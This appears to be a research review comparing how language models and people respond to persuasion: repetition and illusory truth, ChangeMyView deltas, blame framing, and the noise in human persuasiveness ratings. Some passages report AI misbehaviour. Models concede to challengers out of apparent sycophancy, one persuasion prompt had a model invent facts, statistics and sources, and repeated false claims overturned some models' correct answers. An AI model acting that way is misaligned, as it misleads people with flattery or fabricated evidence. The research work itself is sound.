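The second study by Griffin and colleagues used published human results from Bos and colleagues, who had shown each of 7,286 people in 15 countries one of four versions of a news item about a predicted fall in purchasing power. One version was neutral, one blamed politicians, one blamed immigrants and one blamed both. Readers rated on seven-point scales how much they agreed with the item and how willing they were to act on it, for instance by sharing it. Bos and colleagues expected blame to raise both ratings, especially among readers with a strong sense of relative deprivation, the feeling of being economically, socially and politically vulnerable.

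To test the model, Griffin and colleagues wrote each simulated reader's age, gender, country, politics and sense of deprivation into a partly completed survey, added the news item and had the model fill in a rating. They meant to match the human sample but reached their monthly usage limit after 2,153 simulated readers.

They tested 12 effects, four of which appeared in neither people nor the model. The table shows the other eight, in points on the seven-point scale. Figures in parentheses are not reliably different from zero.

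| Effect | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blaming politicians, on agreement | +0.08 | +0.48 |
| Blaming immigrants, on agreement | −0.12 | −0.93 |
| Blaming immigrants, on willingness to act | −0.24 | −1.09 |
| Blaming politicians, on willingness to act | (+0.04) | +0.46 |
| Extra effect of blaming both, on agreement | (−0.14) | +0.54 |
| Extra effect of blaming both, on willingness to act | (+0.15) | +0.32 |
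| Blaming politicians, extra willingness per point of deprivation | +0.06 | (0.00) |
| Blaming immigrants, extra willingness per point of deprivation | +0.09 | (−0.03) |

Bos and colleagues were surprised to find that blaming immigrants had a negative effect, and the model reproduced this result. Reproducing a surprising result is better evidence that the model responds as people do than reproducing one that theory predicts. However, their article was published in 2020, so the model's training text may have included it.

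The model ranked the two kinds of blame in the same order as people did, but exaggerated the gap between them. Where both showed an effect, the model's was four to eight times as large. Its average willingness to act was also nearly two points higher than people's, and its ratings varied only about half as much. Simulated readers with higher deprivation scores agreed more with the item overall, but the model missed both effects that depend on the reader's sense of deprivation, so it did not show which readers each kind of blame would move to act. Griffin and colleagues suspect it missed these effects because they drew each simulated reader's traits independently, whereas in real people deprivation probably correlates with political views and other traits.

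### Four newer models in a simulated news feed

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested the same 100 statements on four small models: Google's Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7 billion), Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. Small models suit simulations of social media because they are fast. The experiment had no human participants.

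The researchers told the model that it was a Twitter user and showed it five feeds of four tweets each. The model could reshare a tweet, comment on it or do nothing. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 tweets appeared once each. Later in the same conversation, the model rated the repeated statement and three new ones on a seven-point scale for truth, importance, interest or sentiment. The researchers tested each statement with ten different sets of surrounding tweets and ran each set three times.

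This produced 336,000 ratings, but they provide less evidence than 336,000 independent ratings would, because the three identical runs gave practically identical answers. This happened even at a high temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random.

The next table gives the average difference between repeated and new statements, again with unreliable differences in parentheses.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment | Researchers' interpretation |
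|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 | illusory truth effect |
| Qwen2.5 | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 | mere exposure effect |
| Llama 3.1 | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 | small illusory truth effect, reversed mere exposure |
| GPT-5 nano | (−0.04) | (0.00) | −0.26 | −0.08 | no effect on truth |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. But average rises are hard to compare when ratings start from different levels, and Gemma's results imply that new statements averaged about 3.8 for truth and 4.5 for importance. The offset avoids this problem because it gives the change for a statement that starts in the middle of the scale. Bouleimen and colleagues calculated it for their models at the high temperature, and the table below compares it with the 2023 results,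 which used a six-point scale.

| | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | +0.26 | (−0.11) | (−0.03) | (−0.04) |
| GPT-3 (2023) | +0.54 | (0.00) | (−0.20) | (+0.03) |
| Gemma 3 | +0.87 | +0.88 | +0.35 | +0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 | +0.91 | +1.00 | +0.64 | +0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 | +0.26 | (+0.08) | (+0.02) | −0.23 |
| GPT-5 nano | (−0.06) | (0.00) | −0.12 | −0.07 |

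On this measure, Gemma's truth and importance ratings rose equally, and its results look much like Qwen's. Bouleimen and colleagues recommend Gemma as the closest approximation to people for simulating misinformation, but the pattern across the four scales suggests that Llama is closer. Llama is the only one of the four models whose truth ratings rose while its other ratings stayed level or fell. The size of the rise in truth ratings cannot show which model is most like people, because it varies too much between human studies. In *The Trajectory of Truth* by Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), people's truth ratings rose by 0.68 on a seven-point scale when they rated the claims straight after reading them.

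The news feed also introduces influences other than repetition. The model had to reshare or comment on at least one tweet, and in the researchers' sample conversation it reshared the repeated claim twice before rating it. A high rating could then reflect consistency with its earlier endorsement, which is closer to commitment than to repetition. The model might also treat five tweets making the same claim as agreement among five people. Comparing the ratings of claims a model reshared with those of claims it ignored would help separate the effects of repetition and commitment.

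The surrounding tweets mattered about as much as the statement itself. Differences between statements accounted for 24% of the variation in ratings and differences between feeds for 25%, while repetition, the choice of scale and the choice of model together explained only 6%. The design cannot show which features of the other tweets affected the ratings. Nor can the analysis show whether the feed changes the effect of repetition, because it assumed that the gap between repeated and new statements was the same in every feed.

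### Memory and text in context

People in these experiments have only a memory of the earlier claim, while the models still had its exact wording in the prompt. Griffin and colleagues considered running the two phases as separate prompts but rejected this because nothing would carry over from the first phase, so no effect could appear. They also considered training the model further on the statements, which would change the model itself. They thought this was more like learning facts at school than reading a claim once, and did not try it.

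Repetition could therefore affect a model in at least two ways. Griffin and colleagues suggest that a model's internal activity may differ when a statement is a repeat, and that the model may have learned to treat this difference as a sign of truth, much as people treat ease of processing. Alternatively, the model may use the earlier text as information, which need not involve ease of processing. In ordinary writing, a claim repeated without objection is often one the writer accepts, so a model that has learned this pattern would rate the claim as more likely to be true.

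People and models should differ most in how delay affects them. Henderson and colleagues had people sort statements by topic and then rate different batches of them over the following month. Among the 567 people analysed, the gap in ratings between repeated and new statements was 0.68 points immediately, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. Ye and colleagues found no such steady decline when they compared studies with different delays, but those studies also differed in other ways. Time doesn't change the text in a model's prompt, so if a simulation keeps the whole conversation, a claim from the first simulated day is intact on the thirtieth. If the software deletes old messages to save space, the effect of repetition should vanish as soon as the claim is deleted. Whoever builds the simulation therefore largely decides what a simulated user forgets. More text between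 the two encounters might also weaken the effect, but neither experiment on models tested this.

Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and asked for truth ratings a week later. Ratings rose with repetition, but by less and less, roughly following the logarithm of one plus the number of earlier exposures. On such a curve, going from no exposures to one adds as much as going from one to three, or from 13 to 27. A language model's ratings might rise more steeply if it counted each repeat as new evidence. Existing experiments cannot show whether this happens, because Griffin and colleagues used one earlier exposure and Bouleimen and colleagues always used five.

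Repetition can also backfire with people. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which a newspaper article made the same claim about microcredit up to seven times. Readers took the repetition as an attempt to persuade them, which made them believe the claim less. GPT-5 nano might have rated repeated statements as less interesting for a similar reason, or simply because they were no longer new.

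Repetition makes people more inclined to believe a false claim, such as that the leopard is the fastest land animal, even if they know it is false. The title of *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* indicates that the effect extends to contested claims that readers have reason to reject. According to Ye and colleagues, it is less reliable for extremely implausible claims. Three of the newer models also raised their ratings most for claims they had rated as false. The line fitted to Gemma's ratings predicts a rise of about two points for a claim that it rates 1 when new, and a slight fall for one that it rates 7. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a rating at the bottom of the scale can only go up.

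Warnings attached to a claim could help show whether a model uses earlier text as information or simply responds to repeated words. In the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, the average effect of repetition was +0.43 standard deviations when nothing at the first exposure indicated that the claim was false, and −0.18 when something did. Simple labels alone did little, while feedback and information about unreliable sources worked better. People may forget a warning and still find the claim familiar, but a model has both the warning and the claim in its prompt. If it uses earlier text as information, the warning should keep working for as long as it stays there. If repeating the words is enough, the model's rating of the claim should rise despite the warning.

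Repetition might also make a model less certain of its answers without convincing it of the claim. Bouleimen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fastowski and Kasneci in which repeated false information increased a model's uncertainty and sometimes overturned correct answers. Llama 2 quickly became less accurate, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o stayed accurate. If repetition only increased uncertainty, ratings of false claims would rise towards 4, the point labelled "uncertain", and claims already at 4 would stay there. But Gemma and Qwen raised their ratings of claims that started at 4 by about 0.9 points, so uncertainty can't fully explain the effect in those models. In Llama 3.1 the rise was only about 0.26, so uncertainty could explain more of the effect there.

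Repeating claims did not sway GPT-5 nano, but this may not hold for other kinds of persuasion or for larger GPT-5 models. Bouleimen and colleagues cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion. Unlike a repeated tweet, a discussion can introduce new arguments.

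## Real debates whose outcome is known

Most attempts at persuasion offer reasons rather than just repeating a claim. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, with at least 500 characters of explanation, and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster answers it with a delta (Δ) and explains why, which leaves a public record of the reasons that worked. In *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues collected about 20,000 of these discussions, dating from January 2013 to August 2015.

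The deltas let researchers test whether models and people agree case by case, by showing a model the same post and reply and asking whether the reply would work. Chen, Chen and Li (2026) did this with eight models in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*. They took replies that had earned a delta directly, without further discussion, and paired each with a random reply to the same post that had not earned one. This gave 3,016 pairs from 2,262 posts.

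The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5. The prompt told the model that it had written the post, showed it one reply and asked whether the reply had changed its view. Both substantial adjustments and complete reversals counted as changes. The prompt did not mention that half of the replies had succeeded.

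### Cohen's kappa

Chen and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of answers match beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of cases in which the two answers match. Expected agreement is the share that would match if each side kept its overall rate of yes answers but gave them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

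The published error rates for GLM-4.7 are enough to work through an example. The percentages are shares of all its judgements.

| | Model says yes | Model says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply succeeded | 19.1% | 30.9% | 50% |
| Reply failed | 13.4% | 36.6% | 50% |
| Total | 32.5% | 67.5% | 100% |

The model was right in 19.1% + 36.6% = 55.7% of cases. If its answers were unrelated to the outcomes, it would still be correct for 32.5% of the successes and 67.5% of the failures, an average of 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.557 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.114.

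Half of the replies succeeded by design, so the agreement expected by chance is 50% for every model, however often it answers yes. The eight kappas ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, so the models were right 54% to 59% of the time. With about 6,000 judgements per model, even the lowest figure is reliably above chance, but none is far above it.

### Resistant and receptive models

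The models made about the same number of errors but of different kinds. GLM-4.7, GPT-4o-mini and the larger Qwen were resistant: they mostly erred by rejecting replies that had worked. Gemini, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.5 and the smaller Qwen were receptive and mostly erred by accepting replies that had failed. MiniMax-M2.5 made both errors equally often, but it was also the least stable, giving the same answer in three repeated runs for only 58.5% of replies.

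The next table is calculated from the published error rates of three models.

| Model | Successful replies accepted | Failed replies accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 (resistant) | 38% | 27% | 55.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 (neutral) | 57% | 44% | 56.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (receptive) | 84% | 75% | 54.4% |

The large differences between these models may reflect only how readily each one answers yes. Suppose that each model in effect scores every reply and answers yes above some cut-off, and that the scores of successful and failed replies follow bell curves of equal width. The rates in the table then imply that a random successful reply would outscore a random failed one about 59% of the time in all three models. For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives at least 62%.

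The models also agreed with one another more than with the posters. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548, and even the lowest value was higher than the best kappa between a model and the posters. That lowest value, between GLM-4.7 and Gemini, understates how similar the two are, because Gemini said yes so much more often that their kappa could not have exceeded about 0.22. Given their error rates, a kappa of 0.190 implies that Gemini accepted about 97% of the replies that GLM-4.7 accepted.

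The models also match people poorly in how often they are persuaded. Based on Tan and colleagues' figures, roughly one in every hundred comments on the forum earned a delta, while even the resistant GLM-4.7 accepted more than a quarter of the replies that had failed. The posters in this sample were probably easier to persuade than most, since at least one reply had changed each poster's mind, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

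### Cues in the wording

Chen and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each of nine features of the post and reply related to success when the others were held constant. They ran it once on the posters' deltas and once on the answers of all eight models together. The table gives the odds ratios for the six features of the reply, with parentheses around those not reliably different from 1. A ratio of 1.46 means that one step up in the feature, presumably one standard deviation, multiplies the odds of success by 1.46, which would raise a 50% chance to 59%. A ratio below 1 means that the odds of success fall as the feature increases.

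| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Contains a link | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Words that differ from the post's | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Assertive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | (1.01) |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | (1.06) | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" | (1.03) | 0.90 |

Length and links helped with both people and models, and length had the strongest effect on each. The clearest difference was that replies introducing new vocabulary did better with people and worse with models. Tan and colleagues had already found that posters prefer replies whose content words differ from their own, and the pattern held when the researchers cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter. Both analyses use the same forum over the same years, so the newer one is not independent confirmation.

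The measure counts words, so a reply can score as novel by using synonyms. Still, it makes sense that posters prefer new material, since they have already considered what they wrote. A model may instead treat overlap with the post as a sign that the reply answers it.

"We" language made models less likely to favor a reply but had no reliable effect on people. This is surprising because unity prompts, which appeal to a shared group, worked on models in the experiment by Meincke and colleagues. But "we" in a debate can mean society in general or the people on one side, so its frequency is a weak measure of such appeals.

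Assertive wording helped only with people, but the gap between 1.07 and 1.01 is small and, judging by the reported significance levels, could be due to chance. Tan and colleagues also found more hedging in successful replies, which seems to count against assertive wording, although longer replies contain more of most things. People and models do not really differ on lists and bullet points. The two ratios are almost identical, although only the models' ratio counts as reliable.

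The remaining three features describe the post, and they do not allow a valid comparison between models and people. Every post in the sample has as many successful replies as failed ones, so a post's length cannot by itself predict whether a reply succeeded. Chen and colleagues report that longer posts are harder to overturn, with a ratio of 0.95 for people and 0.83 for models. The human ratio can differ from 1 only because the regression also adjusts for the replies, and long posts attract different replies from short ones. The models could accept both replies or neither, so their ratios can reflect how the post itself affected persuasion. The models were harder to persuade when the post was long, and easier when it contained many first-person words such as "I" and "my" (1.16).

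The type of claim mattered less, and agreement between models and posters was similar for factual claims, value judgements and policy proposals.

### Reason, emotion and credibility

Chen and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, label each reply for logos, pathos and ethos, and a reply could receive more than one label. They conclude that models give too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to credibility. The table shows the persuasion rates behind this conclusion, with numbers of replies and 95% intervals calculated from the published percentages.

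| Tactics in the reply | Number of replies | People | Interval for people | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathos alone | about 60 | 41.67% | 30–54% | 24.34% |
| Ethos alone | about 13 | 30.77% | 13–58% | 29.65% |
| Ethos and pathos | at most about 100 | 42.86% | 33–53% at best | 49.08% |
| Logos, pathos and ethos | about 920 | 57.08% | 54–60% | 65.93% |

The sample fixes the average human rate at 50%, so the human rates don't measure the chances of success on the forum. A rate of 41.67% means only that purely emotional replies did somewhat worse than the average reply in the sample.

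The evidence that people and models respond differently to emotion comes only from replies that use pathos alone, which make up 1.0% of all replies. Of about 60 such replies, 25 earned a delta. The gap between people and models is 17 points, with a rough 95% interval of about 2 to 32 points. It is also the largest gap among seven combinations of tactics, and the largest of several noisy gaps tends to overstate the true one. Models probably do respond less than people to a purely emotional reply, but the difference could be large or trivial.

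Labelling errors could also matter. Two human annotators agreed on the tactics with a kappa of 0.660, and GPT-5.1 agreed with them at 0.570 and 0.735, which is about as good as human labelling. But even a low error rate can distort a small group. Around 1,560 replies combined logos with pathos. If GPT-5.1 missed the logos in 1% of them, about 16 of the 60 replies in the pathos group would be there by mistake.

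The evidence on credibility is weaker. Only 0.2% of the replies use ethos alone, and their human rate comes from 4 deltas in 13 replies, which is too few to show whether ethos works better or worse than pathos on people. The 6-point gap for ethos with pathos is smaller than the margin of error. The gap for all three tactics together is reliable, but that comparison doesn't isolate ethos.

The last row shows that models responded more strongly than people to the full combination. Models accepted 50.1% of the replies that used logos alone and 65.93% of those that used all three tactics, a rise of 16 points. For people, the combination did about 8 points better than the other replies. Length probably contributes to this, because a reply with statistics, a personal story and an appeal to sympathy is usually longer than one with only statistics, and the comparison of tactics does not adjust for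 length.

A firmer test of emotion would compare the 1,560 replies that combine logos and pathos with the roughly 2,470 that use logos alone. This comparison also matches the choice the forum's writers face, because almost every reply contains some reasoning and the writer only decides whether to add an emotional appeal. Purely emotional appeals may do better elsewhere, such as in live conversation. Anyone who uses the rates in the table to calculate what a persuader would learn in training should carry the intervals through the calculation.

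Other analyses of the forum suggest that "emotion" is too broad a label for what persuades people there. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) sorted replies into ten strategies, again with a language model's help, and estimated how each related to deltas. Conceding points and looking for compromise more than doubled the odds of success, and building empathy and rapport raised them by about half. Emotional appeals had no clear effect, but that category also included personal attacks and rhetorical questions. Logical reasoning had a slightly negative coefficient. These figures are hard to interpret on their own because the regression lets each strategy's effect vary with a language model's forecast for the discussion.

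Tan and colleagues found that successful replies used calmer words, and this also held when they made the replies equally long. Chen and colleagues would label a reply as pathos even if it expressed sympathy in calm words. Their category therefore combines empathy, which seems to help persuade people, and emotional intensity, which seems to hurt. Separating the two might reveal a larger difference between people and models, or no difference.

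### Answering as the poster or as an observer

The results so far are first-person judgements, in which the model answers as the person who wrote the post. Chen and colleagues also collected third-person judgements by telling the model that it was an impartial observer and asking it to predict whether the reply had changed the poster's view. They kept the rest of the prompt nearly the same.

All eight models became more resistant, accepting fewer of the replies that had succeeded and fewer of those that had failed. Gemini changed most, from accepting 80% of replies to 20%, and it gave the same answer in both roles for only 41% of them. Its accuracy was similar in the two roles (54.4% and 53.2%). GLM-4.7, which was already resistant, gave the same answer in both roles for 90% of replies.

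Changing the role in the simulated user's prompt lowered acceptance by 24 to 26 points for replies that included logos and by 14 to 20 points for the rest. The ranking of tactics changed much less. In both roles, pathos alone was the least effective and the combination of all three tactics was the most effective. How easily a simulated user is persuaded can therefore depend more on the role in its prompt than on what the persuader writes.

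Chen and colleagues attribute the shift to sycophancy. In the first-person version, the challenger addresses the model directly, which may push it to concede, and an observer is not under that pressure. Alternatively, the observer prompt may lead the model to use what it knows about the forum. Deltas are rare, so someone predicting whether a random reply earned one should nearly always say no.

Telling the observer model that half of the replies succeeded would help separate these explanations. The model should answer yes more often if it was relying on the rarity of deltas, but its answers should change little if the shift comes from removing the pressure to agree.

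People tend to show the opposite pattern, believing that persuasive messages influence others more than themselves. Psychologists call this the third-person effect. The comparison is only approximate, because people in studies of this effect judge their own reactions, while a model told that it wrote a post is still playing someone else.

### How well human outsiders predict the same outcomes

The models' kappa was below 0.2, which may partly reflect how hard it is to predict one stranger's reaction to one comment. We can't conclude that models respond differently from people until we know how well other people make the same predictions.

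Hidey and McKeown (2018), in *Persuasive Influence Detection*, paid crowdworkers to read 200 ChangeMyView discussions, each with one challenger who had won a delta and one who had not. The workers had to spend at least five minutes on each discussion and justify every answer in at least 20 words. Their majority vote on whether a challenger had convinced the poster was right 57.14% of the time. Their vote on which of the two challengers was more convincing was right 54.84% of the time. The margins of error are about five and seven points, respectively, so the second result is compatible with guessing.

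The workers' accuracy of 57.14%, in a sample where half of the challengers succeeded, corresponds to a kappa of 0.14. This is in the middle of the models' range of 0.079 to 0.178, so the workers did no better than the models, even though they saw everything a challenger had written in the discussion and the models saw only the first reply. The tasks also differed in perspective, because the workers judged as observers while the models' kappas in this range come from first-person answers.

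Much of what decides the outcome is probably not in the text. Tan and colleagues found that, in discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. In their pairs of similar replies, order of arrival alone predicted the winner 54.3% of the time. In their small pilot, people read two original posts and guessed which poster would be open to persuasion. They were right half the time, the same as chance.

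The deltas are also imperfect. In Chen and colleagues' data, a reply counts as a failure even if it started a discussion that changed the poster's mind three comments later.

Even so, the outcomes are more predictable than the crowdworkers' results suggest. Hidey and McKeown trained a neural network on thousands of past discussions, and on the same 200 it picked the right challenger 71.99% of the time. Tan and colleagues also beat the crowdworkers with much simpler methods, reaching 60% on pairs of opening replies using length alone and 65% using the overlap in wording between reply and post.

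Language models without such training do not reach those figures. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) had five models score replies one at a time from 1 to 10. The successful reply scored higher in 54% to 57% of pairs. Asking the models to compare two replies side by side did not work, because they tended to choose whichever came second.

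| Method | One challenger or reply | Which of two |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Crowdworkers, majority vote | 57% | 55% |
| Eight models answering as the poster | 54–59% | not tested |
| Five models scoring replies separately | not tested | 54–57% |
| Length alone | not tested | 60% |
| Overlap in wording with the post | not tested | 65% |
| Network trained on past deltas | 63% | 72% |

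The samples behind these figures differ, so gaps of a few points mean little. But the systems fitted to real outcomes do better than both untrained models and untrained people. This suggests the kappas are low partly because individual posters are hard to predict, and partly because the models, like the crowdworkers, miss information in the text.

Forecasts of whole discussions look no better. Freeborn and colleagues showed two Llama 3.1 models part of a discussion and asked how likely the poster was to change their mind. The forecasts were less accurate than giving every discussion the same probability, and still slightly less accurate after the researchers used some of the data to rescale them. The discussions are more than ten years old, so all of these models may have been trained on them. Memorising any outcomes would have raised the models' scores, so they could do even worse on new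 discussions.

The results change when models predict the verdict of many readers instead of one person's reaction. In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested models on 833 political debates from debate.org, where users voted on which side made the more convincing arguments. The models could answer "for", "against" or "tie", so random guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-4, now an old model, matched the majority verdict in 60.50% of debates, and individual voters matched it 60.69% of the time. The other models did much worse, and Llama 2 was right only 24.91% of the time.

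Rescala and colleagues also asked GPT-4 and crowdworkers to predict which side a voter agreed with after a debate, given the debate and the voter's characteristics, such as age, religion and political party. GPT-4 was right in 44.38% of cases and crowdworkers in 39.86%, a difference within the margin of error. This task does not measure persuasion directly, because voters' opinions after the debate could mostly be the ones they held before it. In predicting those earlier opinions, a classifier trained on other voters was right at least 55% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4 and 39% for crowdworkers.

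The other ChangeMyView results also lack this baseline. Models agree with one another more than with the posters, but human outsiders might too, since they also don't know what the posters know about themselves. Like models, outsiders might prefer replies that stay close to the post, or dismiss a purely emotional one. Having several people judge the replies that Chen and colleagues used would show whether these tendencies are specific to models or shared by anyone reading someone else's argument. If models agreed with these readers as often as the readers agreed with one another, a model could stand in for a typical reader, though not for the poster.

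## Ratings of persuasiveness by people and by models

A delta records how one person reacted to one reply. To find out how a typical reader reacts, researchers can show an argument to several people and either ask how persuasive it is or measure how far it shifts their views. They can then put the same questions to a language model and compare the answers. Some comparisons suggest that models judge persuasion about as well as people do, while others suggest that they judge it badly. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers asked people and how many people they asked.

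### A model skeptic and human judges

Breum and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind. Their persuader and their climate change skeptic both ran on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The skeptic received a single argument, and its prompt made its skepticism soft, moderate or hard. On average, persuasion rates fell by 48% from the soft version to the moderate one and by another 73% from moderate to hard, so the hard version was persuaded about one-seventh as often as the soft one.

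Arguments written to convey trust or support persuaded the moderate skeptic more than half the time. Arguments conveying status came next at about 40%, followed by those conveying knowledge. Arguments conveying identity or conflict did worse than arguments written with no tactic in the prompt. The order was similar at the other levels of stubbornness, except that knowledge and similarity did notably worse with the hard skeptic.

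On the human side, the researchers had 2,016 choices between two arguments after excluding 16 crowdworkers who failed quality checks. They turned these into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also works for ranking chess players from the results of their games. It gives each tactic a strength p and assumes that tactic i beats tactic j with this probability:

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

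A tactic with a strength of 3 should win 75% of its comparisons with a tactic of strength 1. The method finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable.

People ranked knowledge far ahead of everything else. Status, trust and support came next, and identity and conflict ranked low, as they had with the model. Arguments with no tactic also did better with people than with the model. This fits the preference for knowledge, because these arguments were worded much more like the knowledge arguments than like any others.

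The size of knowledge's lead is uncertain. The ranking uses only pairs on which at least 80% of workers agreed, and leaving out pairs with less agreement makes any gap look wider. The order hardly changed when the researchers varied this threshold. They also used only five pairs of arguments to compare any two tactics, so one unusually good argument could have affected the result.

A bigger problem is that people judged only arguments that had already convinced the model. The data can't show whether people and the model agree on individual arguments, and the selection can distort the ranking. Suppose that half of the support arguments convince the model but only 30% of the knowledge arguments do. If arguments that convince the model are even slightly more likely to appeal to people, the remaining knowledge arguments have passed a stricter filter, and people will like them more than a random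 sample of knowledge arguments.

This effect is probably small. On a bell curve, the top 30% average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and the top half average 0.80, a difference of 0.36. Only part of that difference would appear in people's scores, in proportion to the correlation between their scores and the model's. With a correlation of 0.3, knowledge would gain about 0.1 standard deviations, which is too little to explain a wide lead. Identity and conflict were also selected most strictly, yet they still ranked low.

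The difference in audience may matter more. The model played a skeptic, while the workers judged as themselves, and many of them presumably already accepted climate change. Facts may seem more convincing to people who already agree with the conclusion. But Breum and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of Reddit by Monti and colleagues in which knowledge was the tactic most strongly linked to real changes of opinion. People's preference for facts is therefore unlikely to result only from who did the judging.

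### Attitude change in Anthropic's experiment

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Anthropic, 2024) measured how much an argument changed readers' opinions instead of asking which argument was better. Researchers wrote 56 claims about 28 issues on which few people have settled views, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration. Human participants and Claude models then wrote arguments of about 250 words in support of each claim. Each reader rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument and rated their support again.

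Three people read each argument, and most readers changed their rating by one point or not at all. As a control, other readers saw arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings barely changed.

The models wrote under four prompts, which gives some evidence about tactics. Logical reasoning and evidence persuaded people more than rhetorical and emotional language did, in line with the crowdworkers' preference for facts. The most persuasive prompt overall let the model make up facts, statistics and "credible" sources.

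Anthropic also used models in place of human readers. The models' scores "did not correlate well" with the human results, but Anthropic gave no figure for the correlation. It suggested that models may favour their own arguments, agree too readily with what they read, or lack the social understanding the task requires.

Another possibility is that the human ratings were too noisy for anything to correlate well with them. Anthropic released its data, which cover 1,313 arguments with three human ratings each. A later reanalysis compared pairs of readers who had read the same argument and started from the same rating. In the 795 such pairs, both readers changed their ratings by the same amount 52% of the time, and the correlation between their changes was only about 0.2.

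Three GPT models predicted how readers' views would change and were right in 43% to 53% of cases. The better ones did about as well as a second reader, but all three did worse than always predicting "no change", which would have been right 65% of the time. The models also tended to overestimate the changes.

### How noise limits a correlation

Charles Spearman published the relevant formula in 1904:

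observed r = true r × √(reliability of the model's scores × reliability of the human scores)

The true r is the correlation that would appear if neither set of scores contained any noise. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the arguments. Averaging over more readers raises it. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, plan their sample sizes with a standard formula, which looks like this for an average over n readers:

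reliability = B / (B + W/n)

B is the variance between arguments, and W is the variance between readers of the same argument. A correlation of 0.2 between two readers means about a fifth of the variation in one reader's changes comes from the argument. If the total variance is 1, B is 0.2 and W is 0.8, so the reliability of a three-reader average is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/3) = 0.43.

Suppose a model's score for every argument matched the change that argument would cause in the average reader. Its true r would be 1 and its scores would contain no noise, but its observed correlation with the three-reader averages would be only √0.43 = 0.65. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a model with a true r of 0.5.

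| Readers per argument | Reliability | Observed r, perfect model | Observed r, true r of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.47 |

A low correlation is weak evidence that models can't judge persuasion unless we know how noisy the human scores were. "Did not correlate well" could describe an observed correlation of 0.3 or 0.05. With three readers per argument, the first would imply a true correlation of about 0.46, which is respectable, and the second would imply 0.08, which is poor.

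Collecting more arguments makes the observed correlation more precise, but only more readers per argument can raise its ceiling. Noise in the human ratings can't explain why the GPT models predicted changes that were too large, because random errors mostly cancel out in the average.

The formula also counts some lasting differences between readers as noise. For example, a nurse may find an argument about hospital funding moving for reasons that other readers don't share, and she might react the same way again next week. A simulated user would have to reproduce her reaction if it were meant to represent her, but not if it were meant to represent the average reader.

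Noisy judgements can still produce a stable ranking if there are enough of them. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) ranked 22 debaters, made up of 13 students and nine versions of three language models. Crowdworkers who compared excerpts from the debates agreed only slightly, at 0.188 on a measure much like kappa. But each debater's rank was based on 882 judgements, and the researchers found the rankings highly stable. All nine model versions ranked above all 13 students. A ranking of tactics can be reliable for the same reason, even if raters often disagree about which of two arguments is better.

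### Ratings and changes of opinion

Ratings like the crowdworkers' are cheaper to collect than opinions before and after a message, and people who design public campaigns often use such ratings to choose between messages. Researchers call the rating perceived effectiveness, and the change in attitudes or behaviour that the message causes actual effectiveness.

*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between ratings of persuasiveness and attitudes after correcting for noise. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe approached the problem as a campaign would face it, asking whether the message people rate higher also persuades better when tested on a different group. In his 2018 analysis of 151 pairs of messages, it did so in only 58%.

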